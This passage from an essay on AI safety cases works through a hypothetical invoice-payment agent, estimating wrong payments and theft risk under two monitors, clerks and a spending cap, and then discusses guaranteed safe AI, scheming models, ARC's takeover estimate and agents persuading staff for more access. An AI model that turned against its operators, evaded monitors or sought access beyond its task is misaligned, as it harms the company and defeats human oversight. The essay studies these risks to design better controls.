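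A company that treats its model as an untrusted component therefore relies almost entirely on control. This is reasonable for an invoice agent because the company decides what the agent can access.

Feakins and colleagues object that cases like these mostly address the decision to release a finished model. Aerospace engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only one piece of evidence. This criticism matters less to a company that rents its model, since the company can still design the rest of the system with safety in mind.

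### A case for the invoice agent

The company might claim that, over the next year, this version of its system will make at most ten wrong payments in 100,000, and that no single incident will cost more than £400,000. It could support this with six smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay only registered suppliers, within open orders | A machine-checked proof, and a search for other routes to the bank | A route that nobody found |
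| At most 100 wrong payments a year pass the payment rule | A trial on live invoices alongside the clerks | New suppliers and new frauds |
| Each of two monitors flags 95% of those | 200 planted errors | Real errors unlike the planted ones |
| The clerks stop 95% of the wrong payments flagged to them | Planted errors that arrive without warning | Approval out of habit |
| No incident costs more than £400,000 | The balance of the agent's account, which a person tops up each morning | A top-up before anyone notices an attack |
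| The system stays as tested | Change control, and 1,000 old invoices rerun every night | A change that affects none of those invoices |

Suppose the agent would make 1,000 wrong payments a year without safeguards. The payment rule prevents 900 of these, such as payments for goods nobody ordered.

The other 100 wrong payments, typically full payment for a partial delivery, obey the rule, and the monitors should catch them. If each monitor misses 5% and they fail independently, both miss 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 a year. But language models tend to make the same mistakes. If the second monitor misses half of what the first one misses, both miss 2.5 a year. In each case, the clerks also approve 5% of the wrong payments that either monitor flags, which adds about five a year.

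The company also has to estimate the chance of a severe loss. To steal the £400,000, an attacker must take control of the agent, find a route to the bank that avoids the payment software, and move the money before anyone responds to the bank's alert. Suppose the chance of taking control is one in ten each year, and the chance of each later step is one in 20. If the steps are independent, the chance of the theft is one in 4,000 each year.

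Now suppose that one server runs the agent, stores the bank password and receives the bank's alerts. An attacker who breaks into it has perhaps a 50% chance of completing each later step, so the theft happens about once in 40 years. The next table shows the yearly loss if a wrong payment costs £500 on average.

| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments that both monitors miss | 0.25 | 2.5 |
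| Wrong payments flagged, but approved by a clerk | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Total wrong payments | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Ordinary loss | £2,600 | £3,700 |
| Expected loss from theft | £100 | £10,000 |
| Total expected loss | £2,700 | £13,700 |

Shared failures raise the ordinary loss by less than half, but they raise the expected loss from theft a hundredfold. The company can plant errors to measure how often both monitors miss the same ones. It can't watch a thousand break-ins to measure how often the later steps succeed, so it should design those steps to be more independent, for instance by keeping the password and the alerts on separate machines.

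Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is untrue but close enough for the decision at hand. Assuming independence is arguably a felicitous falsehood for the company's ordinary errors, but it is a mistake for theft.

### How much margin the case has

Both totals are below the limit of ten, but they depend heavily on the clerks. If the clerks approved a fifth of the flagged errors out of habit, about 20 wrong payments a year would go out with independent monitors and 22 with overlapping ones. Better training for the clerks might therefore prevent more wrong payments than adding a third monitor.

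The second monitor is harder to justify on cost. It prevents two or three wrong payments a year, worth about £1,200, but could add as many as 1,000 false alarms, which would cost £5,000 at £5 each. Its main benefit is a margin for error. With one monitor, the company would expect 9.75 wrong payments a year, but this would rise to 13.6 if the monitor's true detection rate were 91%, which the test with 200 planted errors can't rule out. Two monitors at 91% would let through 9.3 if half of their misses overlapped.

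Even this margin may be too small. Suppose the trial covered 25,000 invoices and found 25 wrong payments that passed the rule. That suggests 100 a year, but the true figure could plausibly be from 65 to 150. At 150, the company would make about 11 wrong payments a year even with both monitors at 95%. It would have to improve the agent or run a longer trial before it could make its main claim with much confidence.

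These figures don't cover some errors, such as payments to a fraudster whose bank details staff have entered in the supplier register. The company can reduce this doubt by phoning suppliers to confirm every change of details. It has to accept some residual doubt about frauds nobody has thought of, which is easier when the most it can lose at once is £400,000.

### The same case for a general-purpose agent

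Much of the safety case would lose its support if the company gave the same model an employee's computer, with a browser, email, shared files and permission to run programs, and asked it to manage the suppliers.

The company can't list every hazard. An invoice agent does harm by making a wrong payment or failing to make a right one, but this agent could also accept a contract by email, publish a supplier's bank details or delete the accounts. Without a complete list, the company has no figure to replace the 1,000 wrong payments that the calculation started with.

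The proof about the payment software is still valid, but most of the new harms do not involve that software. The cap on the bank account does not limit the harm a leaked file could cause.

There is also no simple fallback. Clerks can take over a queue of invoices, but if someone stops the agent halfway through renegotiating 30 contracts, the promises it has already made won't be in any queue. Software also can't check whether a result is correct. Testers can plant a wrong payment because they know the right one, but experts may disagree about whether a new contract is a good deal, so the company can't measure how often its checks catch bad deals.

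Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to build a case for RobotCorp, an imaginary maker of robots that work alongside people. A team of four, with two supporting researchers, spent 12 weeks on it. The first plan was to deploy Google's Gemini 2.5 for general use in the company, and the team hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's published argument that the model was not capable of severe harm through scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals of its own. But that argument depended on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. It also concerned severe harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

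They called the original case "unmakeable", but made progress by limiting the agent to writing code for one team, adding controls, and changing the decision from whether to deploy it to whether to keep investing in the controls. They still listed 18 doubts, most of them unresolved, including that the defences might share a way of failing and that nobody had derived the target of one in 10,000. Because the company was fictional and the evidence mostly hypothetical, the trial is weak evidence of how dangerous such an agent would be, but it illustrates well how narrowing a task makes a safety case possible.

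*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly suggests limiting the claim to a specific environment with specific oversight. The reviewers point out that a model with little awareness of its situation could still do harm if someone gave it leaked passwords or overly broad tools.

Barrett and colleagues want AI vendors to supply safety cases for their models as components, as suppliers in other safety-critical industries do. In each safety case, the vendor would specify the conditions of use, the known failure modes and the exact version covered. The invoice company could then build on the vendor's evidence, but it would still have to argue that its own system is safe.

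### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ambitious family of approaches, which aims to replace most of these estimates with proofs. These approaches have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't, without requiring the AI itself to be interpretable.

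The payment rule is an easy example because it refers only to requests and records. "Pay only for goods that have arrived" refers to an outcome, so the verifier would need a model of how lorries, warehouse counts and the company's software affect one another. That model would also have to include people, whom nobody can predict accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. For example, the model could let a clerk approve any request, and the company would then have to prove that no approval could lead to a payment for goods that have not arrived.

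The scale for grading specifications runs from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which captures everything people might want in every context. A monitor that follows a written instruction to "flag suspicious payments" is at level 2, because an opaque AI interprets the instruction. The payment rule is at level 3, which covers formal rules that people write for limited properties. Specifications get harder to write as the setting becomes more open. Whether advice is harmful, for instance, can depend on countless facts about the person who receives it.

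A proof is also only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps will hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the company's model is wrong about one payment in 100,000, the formula guarantees only a 37% chance that the property always holds over a year of 100,000 payments. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to this sort of worry by arguing that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but the assumptions can still be false.

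The British government's research agency ARIA has funded work on this idea since 2024. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the methods available then could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised AI because general models were improving faster than expected. The programme's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the current programme director, Ammann, writes that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to use AI to produce verified software, which would make society more resilient whether or not anyone adopts gatekeepers.

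### Where the need for understanding moves

With guaranteed safe AI, people still have to understand and audit what Ammann calls "the specs and surrounding assumptions", because trust in the system rests mainly on them. They don't have to follow the proof, which may be far too long to read, as long as they trust the small program that checks it.

The invoice company therefore has to understand its own business instead of the model's weights. It has to know what the software counts as an open order, when the warehouse marks a delivery complete, and which programs can reach the bank. It can find these things out, but they are easy to get wrong.

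The people who approve the system need some of this knowledge too. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent even though nobody understands the system. They propose that decision-makers show their understanding by explaining the case, predicting what the system would do, challenging the argument and revising it. Decision-makers would also write down what they don't understand and whether it matters. For example, a finance director might have to predict what happens to payments if the warehouse software fails overnight, and if she can't, she probably shouldn't sign. Nobody has tested whether such exercises work, though drafting them led some of the RobotCorp team to admit gaps in their understanding.

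### When an AI's plans exceed what people can judge

All of this assumes that people can recognise a harmful action when they examine it. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that monitoring and control will probably fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. A clerk can count boxes, but suppose an agent proposes a 300-clause supply contract, and a monitor warns that clause 212 would let a supplier take over the company's warehouse in certain circumstances. The warning is of little use if the clerk can't tell whether it is right and has no reason to trust the monitor more than the agent.

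ARC's director gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. "Break down" means that nobody could get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. The director also expects the methods to fail at around the same time, which would be a common-cause failure. The director attributes the problem to neural networks being incomprehensible, and ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations of their behaviour automatically. The director's post is partly a recruitment pitch, but a modest one, since it gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

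Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a related argument about testing in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). Suppose a country wants to know whether Bob would make a safe dictator, so it first makes him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Likewise, an AI that could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else would be in a situation that no test had reproduced. People would have to rely on a theory to predict its behaviour, and theories often fail the first time they are applied in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries but is wrong near the speed of light.

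This objection is much stronger against the general-purpose agent than against the invoice agent. A far more capable model might always get around the payment software and avoid the alarms. If the invoice agent still had a one-in-ten chance each year of turning against the company, the expected loss would be £40,000 a year. That loss is serious but limited, provided the agent could reach only that one account. The agent might also persuade staff to give it more access, so the limit depends on people as well as software. The company has no comparable limit on its losses from the general-purpose agent.

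Bloomfield and Rushby reply that attention should go to present systems, which they call AFGI, for "fairly good" or "fairly general" intelligence. They reason that an existential threat would require far more assurance than today's tests can provide, and that the response would have to come from outside the system, for instance through "coordinated destructive resistance". In October 2025, they also thought such threats were remote because current technology was a long way from real intelligence. They added that humanity owes its power more to cooperation, society and culture than to intelligence.

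The claim that far more capable AI is remote now looks weaker. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that AI agents produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's unwritten reasoning are also evidence against the claim. The point about cooperation also looks weaker, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. None of this shows that AI can overpower humanity, but a safety engineer can no longer dismiss the objection on the grounds that the systems it concerns are far off.

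Bloomfield's position seems to have shifted somewhat. The paper with Barrett describes the Hugging Face attack as more a security engineering problem than a new conceptual one, but says that existing concepts might be inadequate for superintelligence.

The practical advice about present systems is still sound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) finds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but also reports that models' ability and tendency to undermine control have become a major challenge for safety testing.

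A safety case can allow for this by applying only to a stated model and a limited period. Barrett and colleagues limited RobotCorp's claim to three months, and a new version of the model would have to pass validation again before it could add code to the company's products. The invoice company could also repeat validation whenever its vendor replaces the model, reusing the evidence that still applies and collecting the rest again.
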